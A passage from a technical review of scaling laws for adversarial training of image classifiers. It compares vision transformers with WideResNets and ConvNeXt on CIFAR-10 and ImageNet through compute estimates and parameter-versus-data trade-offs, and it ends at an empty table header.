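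The gap then widened because WideResNets got better training images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained WRN-70-16 on 50 million images generated by EDM and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The XCiT networks predate those images, so from 2023 on, comparing architectures on the leaderboard also meant comparing different training data.

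### Transformers with the same synthetic images

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained standard ViTs on the images that Wang and colleagues had generated. They kept most of the WideResNet recipe but changed the optimiser and lowered the TRADES weight β from 5 to 3, which suited the ViTs better. They cut each image into 2×2-pixel patches, which gives 256 tokens, more than ViT-B/16 makes from a full-size ImageNet photograph.

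| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Images seen | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 2,000 | 100M | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 6,000 | 300M | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 2,000 | 100M | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 10,000 | 500M | 95.76% | 74.97% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the last score as 74.94%.)

Larger networks and longer training both raised robustness, as they do for WideResNets. Longer training had not raised robustness in Mo and colleagues' experiments, most likely because they trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images. They also used different patches and a different optimiser, so we can't be sure of the cause from this comparison.

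The "images seen" include many repeats. One image in five was real, so a 2,000-epoch run drew 80 million times from the pool of 50 million synthetic images and used each real image about 400 times. The 10,000-epoch run used each synthetic image about eight times and each real image about 2,000 times. The 500 million images in the last row presumably help less than 500 million new ones would, but nobody has measured the difference.

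### How much of the lead survives

Wu and colleagues report that ViT-L/2, trained for 10,000 epochs, improves on the previous best by 3.9 points. The previous best was a redesigned WRN-70-16, which scored 71.07% after 2,000 epochs. The transformer had five times as many training images and, by the estimate below, about ten times the compute.

A better comparison is WRN-94-16, the 2024 WideResNet that scored 73.71% after training on about 500 million images. Against it, the lead shrinks to 1.26 points. Wu and colleagues discuss this model at the end of the paper but left it out of their main tables because its training images weren't public and they had already finished most of their experiments.

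Wu and colleagues report that one forward pass takes 38.81 billion operations for WRN-70-16 and 21.85 billion for ViT-B/2, but Debenedetti and colleagues measured 77.6 billion for WRN-70-16. The factor of two suggests that Wu and colleagues count a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Their ViT figure also seems to leave out the products between tokens in self-attention, because multiplying 85 million parameters by 257 tokens (256 patches and one extra token used for classification) already gives about 21.85 billion. With both corrections, a forward pass takes about 46 billion FLOPs for ViT-B/2 and 162 billion for ViT-L/2.

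Bartoldson and colleagues count one training step, with its ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, as 27 forward passes. The ViTs had the same number of attack steps and the same type of loss, which gives

$$C \approx 14{,}500\,ND$$

for ViTs with 2-pixel patches on CIFAR-10. This is nearly twice the WideResNet factor of 7,822. With 4-pixel patches it would be about a quarter as large.

The next table uses these estimates. Its last column gives the highest accuracy the WideResNet law predicts for a WideResNet with the same compute and the best images in that study. The law predicts accuracy under PGD, but its predictions for the WideResNets used to test it were within half a point of their AutoAttack scores.

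| Network | Images seen | Training FLOPs | AutoAttack accuracy | Best WideResNet at this compute (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 100M | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 71.31% | 70.4% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100M | $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 70.69% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/2 | 300M | $3.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 72.52% | 72.0% |
| ViT-L/2 | 100M | $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 72.17% | 72.2% |
| WRN-94-16 | 500M | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 73.71% | 73.7% |
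| ViT-L/2 | 500M | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 74.97% | 74.2% |

ViT-L/2 used about 1.5 times as much compute as WRN-94-16. Under the scaling law, a WideResNet would gain about half a point from that much extra compute, which leaves the transformer ahead by roughly 0.8 points. Across the four ViT runs, the transformers lead the predicted WideResNet results by 0 to 0.9 points.

The transformer and WideResNet with the most similar training data are ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16, which were both trained on 100 million images drawn from the same synthetic pool and the same real photographs. ViT-B/2 scored 0.6 points higher with about 60% of the compute. Part of that lead comes from β, since ViT-B/2 scored 70.98% with the WideResNet setting of β = 5. WRN-70-16 was also too large, and WRN-82-8, trained with the same compute on slightly better images, scored a little above ViT-B/2.

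All four ViT scores come from single runs. Random seeds probably matter little, because Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 five times and found a spread of 0.12 points. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained ViT-B/2 for 2,000 epochs with an added loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. They averaged 72.03% over three runs, with a spread of 0.18 points. Their result is also indirect evidence that other groups can reproduce the ViT scores. Differences in training recipe are a bigger worry, because two supposedly identical WideResNets from different groups scored 3.7 points apart, a much larger gap than a lead of 0.8 points.

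With less compute, a vision transformer can do worse than a WideResNet. Huang and colleagues report 66.41% for a ViT-B/2 trained for 500 epochs with a pool of 20 million synthetic images, and 67.31% for a WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs with the same pool. Both runs took a little over $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. But the WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters and 120 million training images, is almost exactly the optimal size for that budget under the scaling law, while the ViT-B/2 was trained on only 0.3 images per parameter. A smaller transformer trained for longer might well have closed the gap.

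The CIFAR-100 results are similar. ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% robust accuracy after 6,000 epochs, 1.4 points above WRN-70-16, but used about six times the compute. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for the same 2,000 epochs as the WideResNet, its robust accuracy was about the same (42.74% versus 42.67%) with 60% of the compute, and its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

On this evidence, vision transformers at least match the robust accuracy of WideResNets at equal compute when each network is a sensible size for its data. They are perhaps slightly ahead, but the evidence is not strong enough to say that they beat WideResNets. Contrary to the old belief, they can compete on small datasets, provided that synthetic images are available.

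### Transformers on the leaderboards

The public rankings don't yet reflect this. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 38 entries for CIFAR-100, and the only transformers were three XCiTs from 2022, in 9th, 11th and 14th place. A WRN-70-16 was first with 42.66%, so ViT-L/2's 44.07% would lead the list if it held up against the stronger attacks that some entries have faced.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 entries for CIFAR-10, none later than 2024. The highest score was 75.28%, for a modified WRN-94-16, which would put a WideResNet 0.3 points ahead of ViT-L/2. The modification comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added an operation before each activation function in the trained network. The operation replaces any feature value close to the feature's average with that average. This removes small disturbances from an attack and raises AutoAttack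 accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% without further training.

That record may overstate the network's robustness, because the operation has no gradient within the flattened range, which can cause gradient masking. RobustBench reports that an attack using a substitute gradient lowered the CIFAR-100 version's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. If the same attack worked as well on CIFAR-10, the modified WideResNet would fall behind ViT-L/2 again. Amini and colleagues present the method as suitable for both convolutional and attention-based networks, so its success on a WideResNet isn't evidence against transformers.

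### A smaller transformer trained for longer

The ViT runs also provide evidence about how to divide compute between network and data. On the same hardware, with batches of 1,024 images, ViT-B/2 trained at 10.34 iterations per second and ViT-L/2 at 3.18. At about 49 iterations per epoch, ViT-B/2 needs about 7.9 hours for 6,000 epochs, and ViT-L/2 needs about 8.5 hours for 2,000.

With nearly the same compute, the smaller network reached 72.52% and the larger one 72.17%. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' advice, based on their WideResNets, to train smaller models on more data. For these two combinations of network and data, the WideResNet formula predicts that the smaller network will lead by 0.1 points, compared with the measured lead of 0.35.

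The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the loss curve is so flat that many other exponents would also predict a near tie. The 0.35-point difference is also only 35 of 10,000 test images, from one run of each network.

The formula predicts larger changes for the other steps between the four runs. The next table gives its predictions for the ViTs' parameter counts and images seen, with an FID of 1.82 for the EDM images and every image counted as new.

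| Change | Gain predicted by the WideResNet formula | Gain measured on ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, from 100M to 300M images | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 100M images, from ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| ViT-L/2, from 100M to 500M images | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |
| All changes, from the weakest run to the strongest | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |

A formula fitted to convolutional networks predicts the overall gain for transformers roughly correctly, but it fits the individual steps less well. In the formula, extra images help networks of every size equally, and each doubling of the data helps a little less than the one before. But ViT-L/2 gained more per doubling than ViT-B/2 (about 1.2 points versus 0.8), even though the longer ViT-L/2 run covered a later stretch of the curve and repeated its images more often. Small WideResNets also made poor use of large datasets, so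 the same capacity limit may apply to ViTs, but at a larger model size.

Wu and colleagues fitted no scaling exponents, and their CIFAR-10 results would not support a fit, because the basic formula has five unknown parameters and they report only four combinations of network and data. Two network sizes are also too few to locate the best size for a given budget or to show how it changes as the budget grows.

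## Balancing model size against data on ImageNet

For WideResNets on CIFAR-10, the best number of parameters and the best number of training images grow at about the same rate. Nobody appears to have fitted this relation for adversarial training on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest substitute, a set of eight runs that trained vision transformers of three sizes on up to 5 billion images with a method called AdvXL. The results fit the idea that parameters and training images should grow together, but they would fit other rules too.

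### Small images first, full-size images last

Adversarial training on large images takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs its own pass through the network, and each extra patch adds computation in a transformer. AdvXL uses fewer attack steps and fewer patches for most of the training.

The first stage, pre-training, uses images shrunk to 112×112 pixels and a one-step attack. Halving the side of the image cuts the number of 16-pixel patches from 196 to 49. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses ImageNet photographs at the usual 224×224 pixels and a three-step attack. Each step has size 4/255, so a single step can reach the edge of ImageNet's usual perturbation budget. The default schedule uses 256 million images for pre-training and only 38 million for fine-tuning, counting repeats.

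Wang, Li and colleagues tested these shortcuts on ViT-B/16. Pre-training on full-size images gave 54.5% robust accuracy under PGD-20, and pre-training on 112-pixel images gave 52.5% with a quarter of the compute. Keeping the images large and hiding three quarters of the patches saved as much compute but gave only 46.5% or 49.3%, depending on which patches were hidden. Extra attack steps in pre-training made almost no difference, with one, two and three steps giving 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%. Fine-tuning with one step instead of three lowered accuracy to 50.6%. Without any fine-tuning, the network reached only 39.3%.

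To get more data than standard ImageNet (ImageNet-1K) provides, they used ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million labelled photographs in 19,000 classes, and two web collections, LAION-400M (400 million images) and DataComp-1B (about 1.3 billion). The web images have captions instead of class labels, so a classifier can't train on them directly.

AdvXL gets around this with a text encoder from CLIP, a method that trains one network on images and another on text so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. The text encoder stays fixed while the vision transformer trains. For a batch of $n$ images, let $v_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $t_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one. The loss is

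$$-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant. The first term is small when a caption matches its own image better than the other images in the batch, and the second when an image matches its own caption better than the other captions. The attacker perturbs the images to raise this loss, for example by making a photograph of a fox match a caption about a boat. Every run still ends with fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, so the finished networks are all ordinary classifiers with 1,000 classes.

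### The eight runs

The next table lists the runs. Compute is in units of $10^{19}$ operations, and "passes" is the number of times the network went through the pre-training dataset.

| Network | Pre-training dataset | Images seen in pre-training | Image side (pixels) | Passes | Compute | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256M | 112 | 200 | 0.5 | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256M | 112 | 200 | 1.7 | 55.0% |
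| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256M | 112 | 200 | 5.7 | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256M | 112 | 20 | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789M | 112 | 60 | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789M | 84 | 60 | 6.3 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56B | 112 | 6 | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12B | 84 | 4 | 26.6 | 68.2% |

The compute figures seem to leave out backward passes. They closely match a count of one forward pass for each attack step and one for the weight update, with a multiplication and an addition counted as one operation. A full count would be roughly five times as high, but the ratios between runs would hardly change.

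On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Going on to ViT-H/14 more than tripled the compute without improving robustness, although clean accuracy rose from 75.0% to 76.7%. In the final version of the paper, robust accuracy is 54.7% for ViT-L/16 and 54.9% for ViT-H/14, which reverses their earlier order, but a gap of 0.2 points is within the sampling error even with all 50,000 validation images.

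With ImageNet-21K and 789 million images, the larger network led by 2.2 points. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models need larger training sets to reach their potential, and note that this agrees with the advice to scale parameters and data equally when training language models.

The agreement is loose. The formula fitted to WideResNets implies that replacing ViT-L/16 with ViT-H/14 should lower the loss by the same amount on any dataset. An equal drop in loss can't raise accuracy by about zero in one case and 2.2 points in the other unless accuracy responds very differently to loss in each. The WideResNets and ViTs on CIFAR-10 also showed signs of departing from the formula in this way, but the departure is bigger on ImageNet.

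Repetition is a likely cause, since the ImageNet-1K runs went through the same images 200 times, while the WideResNets saw each image only once. A larger network can memorise more of its training images, which doesn't help it on new ones. If so, a law for ImageNet needs to account for both the number of different images and the total number seen. AdvXL allows a rough comparison of the two. Switching ViT-L/16 from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K provided ten times as many different images and raised its score by 1.1 points (1.4 in the final version), with the total number seen unchanged. Tripling the total then added another 2.2 points. On ImageNet-1K, by contrast, Wang, Li and colleagues found diminishing gains from training ViT-L/16 for longer.

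### The size of ViT-H/14

The paper's list of final models wrongly gives the size of ViT-H/14 as 304 million parameters, which is the size of ViT-L/16. Placing these runs on a scaling curve requires the correct value of $N$.

The correct figure follows from the network's design. A transformer layer of width $w$ has about $12w^2$ weights, with $4w^2$ in the attention and $8w^2$ in the feed-forward network that follows it. ViT-L has 24 layers of width 1,024, which gives 302 million weights. ViT-H has 32 layers of width 1,280, which gives 629 million, and the patch and position weights bring the total to about 632 million.

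The compute figures confirm that the misprint affects only the parameter count. The 5.7 units for ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-1K match a network of 632 million parameters, and one of 304 million would need less than half as much. The text makes a similar error when it describes ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 as about two and four times the size of ViT-B/16, since the real ratios are about 3.5 and 7.3. A researcher who relied on the printed count would conclude that the step from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 changed only the patch size, and a fit to those numbers could not attribute the gain to $N$.

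### Two ways to double the compute

Three of the ImageNet-21K runs show what additional compute buys when it goes to data and when it goes to the network.

| Change | Images seen in pre-training | Parameters | Compute | Gain under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, more images | 3.1 times | same | 2.0 times | 2.2 points |
| 789M images, ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 | same | 2.1 times | 1.9 times | 2.2 points |

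Doubling the compute added about 2.2 points, whether it went to a larger model or to more data. One would expect equal gains at a compute-optimal point, so these runs seem to be near the best split for their budgets.

The best split between model size and data at one compute budget doesn't determine the exponents, which describe how that split changes as the budget grows. Even if the best $N$ grew only as the 0.3 power of compute, every budget would still have a point where extra compute helped equally whether it went to more images or more parameters. Measuring the exponent would require finding that point at several widely spaced budgets. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.5 makes the best network 3.2 times larger, and an exponent of 0.6 makes it 4 times larger. Standard ViT sizes are 2 to 4 times apart, which is too coarse to distinguish the two exponents.

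The two changes are also hard to compare because they start from different baselines. The first added data to ViT-L/16 trained on 256 million images, and the second enlarged the network from ViT-L/16 trained on 789 million. A direct comparison would need a run of ViT-H/14 on 256 million images from ImageNet-21K. The ImageNet-1K results suggest that this run would have gained little. If so, adding data helped more at first, and a larger network became worthwhile only afterwards. On such a coarse grid, this pattern is consistent with both balanced growth and many kinds of unbalanced growth.

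Several other settings changed along with the size of the network. ViT-H/14 was trained on 84-pixel images cut into 36 patches of 14 pixels each way, while ViT-L/16 had 49 patches. Having fewer patches probably limited the larger network's performance. When Wang, Li and colleagues cut ViT-B/16 from 49 patches to 36 by shrinking its images to 96 pixels, it lost 2.6 points. With 112-pixel images, ViT-H/14 might well have gained more than 2.2 points over ViT-L/16, but by the same way of counting it would have used about 2.7 times as much compute as ViT-L/16 instead of 1.9 times. During fine-tuning, ViT-H/14 had more patches than ViT-L/16 (256 compared with 196) because its patches were smaller.

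The number of attack steps is uncertain too. The preprint lists one pre-training step for this ViT-H/14 run, but two for its final ViT-H/14, which had the same image size. The final version of the paper lists two steps for both and raises the compute of the ImageNet-21K run from 6.3 to 8.1, which is 2.4 times that of ViT-L/16. The tests on ViT-B/16 suggest that the extra step would have changed the compute much more than the accuracy.

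How much compute the extra images add depends on the schedule. Tripling the images for ViT-L/16 only doubled the total compute, because fine-tuning used more than half of the compute in the shorter run and stayed the same length in the longer one. The gain per doubling was about 1.4 points for images and 2.1 points for parameters. If compute were proportional to $N$ times $D$, as in the WideResNet law, this difference would mean that ViT-L/16 was too small for its data. That isn't the case here, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

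Wang, Li and colleagues did not fit exponents, and their results wouldn't support a fit. The eight runs are spread over four datasets with no repeats, and the paper reports accuracies instead of the losses that the formula predicts. The results are enough to rule out the extreme policies of growing only the network or only the number of passes over ImageNet-1K, but they are consistent with a wide range of exponents between those extremes.

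### ConvNeXt falls behind as scale grows

Wang, Li and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 whose design borrows from transformers, with the same two-stage recipe.

| Pre-training dataset | Size of network | ViT, PGD-20 | ConvNeXt, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Base | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| LAION-400M | Large | 62.2% | 58.5% |

ConvNeXt was 1.2 points ahead of the transformer at the smaller scale and 3.7 points behind it at the larger one. The transformer gained 9.2 points from the extra scale, more than twice as much as ConvNeXt.

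Network size explains part of the reversal. The two base models are almost equal, at 86 and 89 million parameters, but ViT-L has about 304 million and ConvNeXt-L only 198 million. If each doubling of parameters adds about 2.1 points, as in the step from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14, the difference in size accounts for roughly 1.3 of the 3.7 points. The remaining two-plus points would come from the architecture or from how well the recipe suits it.

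The small pre-training images may not suit every network. Wang, Li and colleagues could not train a Swin transformer on them, because a 112-pixel image leaves its last stage with a 3×3 grid of features, smaller than the 7×7 window in which it computes attention. ConvNeXt's filters are also 7×7, so small images might handicap it too. But ConvNeXt still performed better at the smaller scale, where the images were just as small, so any such handicap would have to grow with scale to explain the result.

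These two scaling curves apparently cross, which they couldn't do if they were equally steep, like the curves Hestness and colleagues found for different architectures in ordinary training. The crossing suggests that at least one exponent in adversarial training on ImageNet depends on the architecture. However, four single runs are weak evidence, and we can't tell which exponent it would be because the model and the data grew at the same time. On CIFAR-10, the estimated gap between transformers and WideResNets never exceeded a point. But ConvNeXt is not a WideResNet, and nobody seems to have trained large WideResNets on web images to complete the comparison.

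### The 71% result and later work

For their final models, Wang, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 and the larger ViT-g/14 on 5.12 billion images from DataComp-1B, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet at 224 pixels and briefly at 336. Under AutoAttack with RobustBench's ImageNet settings, ViT-H/14 scored 69.8% and ViT-g/14 scored 71.0%. The best earlier network, a Swin-L trained only on ImageNet-1K, scored 59.6%. ViT-g/14 was also robust to kinds of perturbation it was not trained on, scoring 70.4% under an ℓ2-bounded attack. The project's code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), includes the weights of both networks.

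The two final models give the cleanest measurement of the effect of $N$ alone on ImageNet, because they had the same images, patch size and number of attack steps. ViT-g/14 has 1,013 million parameters, 1.6 times as many as ViT-H/14, and used 1.6 times the compute. It scored 1.2 points higher, or about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters, with the same clean accuracy of 83.9%. The sampling error with 5,000 images is about 0.65 points per score, so the true gain could be 50% smaller or larger. No pair of runs at this scale changes only $D$, so we can't compare the effects of $N$ and $D$.

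The 71.0% still appears to be the highest published AutoAttack score for ImageNet, though it isn't on the public RobustBench leaderboard. When Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, the best ImageNet entry scored 62.12% and the newest dated from 2024. The leaderboard is also little help with the balance between $N$ and $D$, because its 30 ImageNet networks differ in architecture, size and recipe, but 29 of them used no extra training data.

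Later work with AdvXL's approach hasn't established how to balance model size against data. In the most relevant follow-up, *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues, including Bartoldson and Kailkhura from the WideResNet study, trained a ViT-H/14 on about 5.8 billion images from DataComp-1B, with captions as targets and no fine-tuning on ImageNet. The network classified images by comparing them with text descriptions of the 1,000 classes. It reached 60.0% on 1,000 ImageNet images under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier network of this kind in their tests. They report only one network size and one training schedule, so the result shows that the method works at this scale but not how to divide compute. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) used the two AdvXL networks as ready-made image encoders.

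One group has fitted a relation between robustness and model size across large vision models, but it measures something else. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared existing pre-trained networks, from ResNet-50 to the largest DINOv2 model, and fitted

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

Each doubling of parameters lowers the success rate by about 4 points. This rate is an average over random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects and two sets of altered or unusual ImageNet-style images. None of these is the worst-case attack that PGD searches for. The formula has no term for the amount of training data, $D$. The larger networks in such a collection were usually trained on more data, so the coefficient of $N$ probably includes some of the effect of $D$. The fitted success rate reaches zero at about 35 billion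 parameters, so the trend can't continue indefinitely.

### What theory says about the number of images

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) address the data side of the problem by studying mathematically when benign overfitting can happen under attack. Benign overfitting occurs when a network fits noisy training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Their analysis uses a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed output layer.

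In their model, each image consists of several patches. One patch carries a signal vector $\mu$ that depends on the class, and the others contain random noise. If $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each of the $d$ values of a patch, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

The result depends on how the perturbation budget compares with the strength of the signal. With a small budget, the attention layer learns to focus on the patch that matters, and benign overfitting occurs once $n \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ exceeds some constant, where $n$ is the number of training images (written $N$ in the paper). Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore quadruples the number of images needed. With a moderate budget, attention stays spread evenly over the patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model, which needs more images or a clearer signal. Once the budget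 is as large as the signal, every classifier misclassifies at least a quarter of the attacked images.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 2 to 22 training examples, then on real images, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their most realistic test used a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They trained only the query, key and value matrices of the last attention layer, about 2% of the network's parameters. Robust accuracy rose when they used more training images or added less noise to them, and a fairly sharp boundary separated success from failure.

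These experiments support the simplest relation, that more and cleaner images make an adversarially trained ViT more robust. They don't give an exponent, because the results appear only as coloured grids of accuracy, and they don't test the effect of $N$, because the ViT-B stayed the same size throughout. They also train only 2% of a pre-trained network, so they differ greatly from AdvXL's runs, which train the whole network.

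The proof requires the width of the attention layer to exceed roughly the square of the number of training images. For ImageNet-1K, that is more than a trillion, while the width of ViT-H is 1,280. The theory therefore applies to networks so large that capacity is never the constraint, and it can't be used to choose a network size for a given number of images.

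## How much robustness extra compute buys

Compute is the easiest measure of scale to compare across settings. A floating-point operation is the same for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 as for a transformer on ImageNet, but the compute required per parameter or per image depends on the network, the image size and the attack.

### What a training step costs

An ordinary training step runs the network forward on an image, then backward to compute how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer needs gradients for both its inputs and its weights. The whole step therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

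In adversarial training, every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. The attacker changes only the image, so the backward pass can skip the gradients for the weights and costs about one forward pass instead of two. Bartoldson and colleagues count a ten-step TRADES update like this:

| Part of the update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean prediction, which the attack tries to change | 1 |
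| Ten attack steps, forward and backward | 20 |
| Predictions on the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both, with gradients for the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total is nine times the cost of an ordinary step. Reusing the clean prediction would save one pass.

Plain PGD training computes the loss only on the attacked image, so an update with $k$ attack steps takes as much compute as $2k+3$ forward passes. That is 23 passes for ten steps, 9 for three and 5 for one. Training on web-scale data relies on the versions with fewer steps. Wang, Xie and colleagues put the usual extra compute for adversarial training at 5 to 10 times, but they trained their own ViT-H/14 in three stages with two, three and four attack steps. By this count, those stages took only 2.3 to 3.7 times as much compute as ordinary training. The last stage used 336-pixel images and took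 about a fifth of the image network's compute, although it used only 2% of the images.

Larger networks may need more attack steps during training. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, the largest XCiT reached 43.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet after training with a one-step attack. Training with two steps raised this to 47.6%, but each update took 40% more compute. Wang, Li and colleagues also used two attack steps to pre-train ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-1K, but one for the smaller ViTs. If this pattern is general, compute rises faster than $N$ times $D$, and a law that assumes fixed compute per parameter will underestimate how much large networks need.

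### A different factor for each architecture

The WideResNet rule, $C \approx 7822\,ND$, is 27 passes multiplied by about 290 FLOPs per parameter in each pass. The 290 follows from the design of the network. A WideResNet has three stages, with feature grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions. The number of filters doubles from one stage to the next, which quadruples the number of weights in a layer. On average, the network therefore uses each weight at

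$$\frac{1\cdot 1024 + 4\cdot 256 + 16\cdot 64}{1+4+16} \approx 146$$

positions. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, which gives about 290 FLOPs. Measurements by Debenedetti and colleagues agree, with 77.6 billion FLOPs per pass for the 266 million parameters of WRN-70-16.

A transformer uses almost every weight once per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, counts 2 FLOPs per parameter per token in the forward pass, plus a term for attention between tokens. For a standard ViT with $t$ tokens and layers of width $w$, this gives

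$$\text{forward FLOPs per parameter} \approx 2t\left(1 + \frac{t}{6w}\right)$$

ViT-B/2 has 257 tokens on CIFAR-10 and a width of 768, so it costs about 540 FLOPs per parameter. ViT-B/16 has the same width and 197 tokens on a full-size ImageNet photograph, which gives about 410. Multiplying by the number of passes gives the factor $k$ in $C \approx k\,ND$:

| Network and images | Training attack | Forward FLOPs per parameter | Passes | Factor $k$ |
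|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, 10 steps | 290 | 27 | 7,800 |
| ViT-B/2, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, 10 steps | 540 | 27 | 14,600 |
| ViT-B/4, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, 10 steps | 130 | 27 | 3,500 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet at 224 pixels | TRADES, 10 steps | 410 | 27 | 11,100 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet at 224 pixels | PGD, 3 steps | 410 | 9 | 3,700 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet at 112 pixels | PGD, 1 step | 100 | 5 | 500 |

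The last two rows describe AdvXL's fine-tuning and pre-training stages. The factor rises about sevenfold within a single training run, so the figure of 7,822 does not hold for transformers or ImageNet.

In the WideResNet law, compute affects the best $N$ only through $C/k$, so the factor $k$ changes the best network size at a given budget but not how fast that size grows with compute. If the rest of the law stayed the same, the factor for ViT-B/2 would make the best network about a quarter smaller than the best WideResNet at the same budget. Both conclusions assume that $k$ is the same for every network size. ViT-H/14 has smaller patches than ViT-L/16, which raises the forward-pass FLOPs per parameter on full-size photographs from about 410 to 530. An exponent fitted to AdvXL's compute figures would include the effect of that increase.

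Parameter counts are also a poor guide to compute when comparing architectures. Wu and colleagues emphasise that ViT-B/2 beats WRN-70-16 with a third of the parameters, but it needs about 60% as much compute per image. WRN-82-8 has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/2 but needs only half as much compute.

For a transformer, $N$ doesn't determine accuracy either, even with the data held fixed. In AdvXL's tests, enlarging the pre-training images from 96 to 224 pixels raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 4.6 points, with essentially the same number of parameters. The WideResNet law has no term for image size, because all its networks used 32×32 images.

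### The 2023 law for compute alone

Debenedetti and colleagues based their law for compute on 320 WideResNets of four sizes, varying the loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training. Some runs used a million synthetic images and others used none. They divided the range of compute into 19 equal bins, took the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

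$$\text{accuracy} = c \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

The fit is moderate ($R^2 = 0.76$) and covers about two orders of magnitude in compute. Electricity cost and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

The reported value of $c$ is 50.86, but the units of compute are unclear. If compute is in plain FLOPs, the formula predicts about 80% accuracy for the largest runs, while the best network reached 60.1%. Ratios of compute don't depend on the units. Tenfold compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much compute, or about 30,000 times as much if the exponent is 0.015, the most that rounding allows.

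Another WideResNet, the 2023 record WRN-70-16, scored 70.69% with far less compute. It processed 100 million images in training. Debenedetti and colleagues had trained a WRN-70-16 on 20 million images, counting repeats, with the same number of attack steps. The record network therefore used about five times as much compute as theirs and scored 10.8 points higher. It also scored 7.1 points higher than the published result they were trying to reproduce.

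The record network had a pool of 50 million synthetic images from a better generator, instead of one million. The 2023 law mostly measures the effect of adding compute without adding images. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed this, since their runs scaled much better with synthetic images than without. Their pessimism about compute is justified for a small, fixed dataset, but their exponent shouldn't be applied when the dataset grows too.

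They considered repeating the study on ImageNet impractical. Even on CIFAR-10, one long run of a large WideResNet took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs.

### Gains per tenfold compute

The later experiments can be compared across settings by the gain in robust accuracy per tenfold increase in compute, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of compute. For example, WRN-94-16 scored 3.02 points higher than WRN-70-16 with 6.85 times the compute, which is $3.02/\log_{10}6.85 \approx 3.6$ points per tenfold increase.

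| Setting | First run | Last run | Test attack | Increase in compute | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
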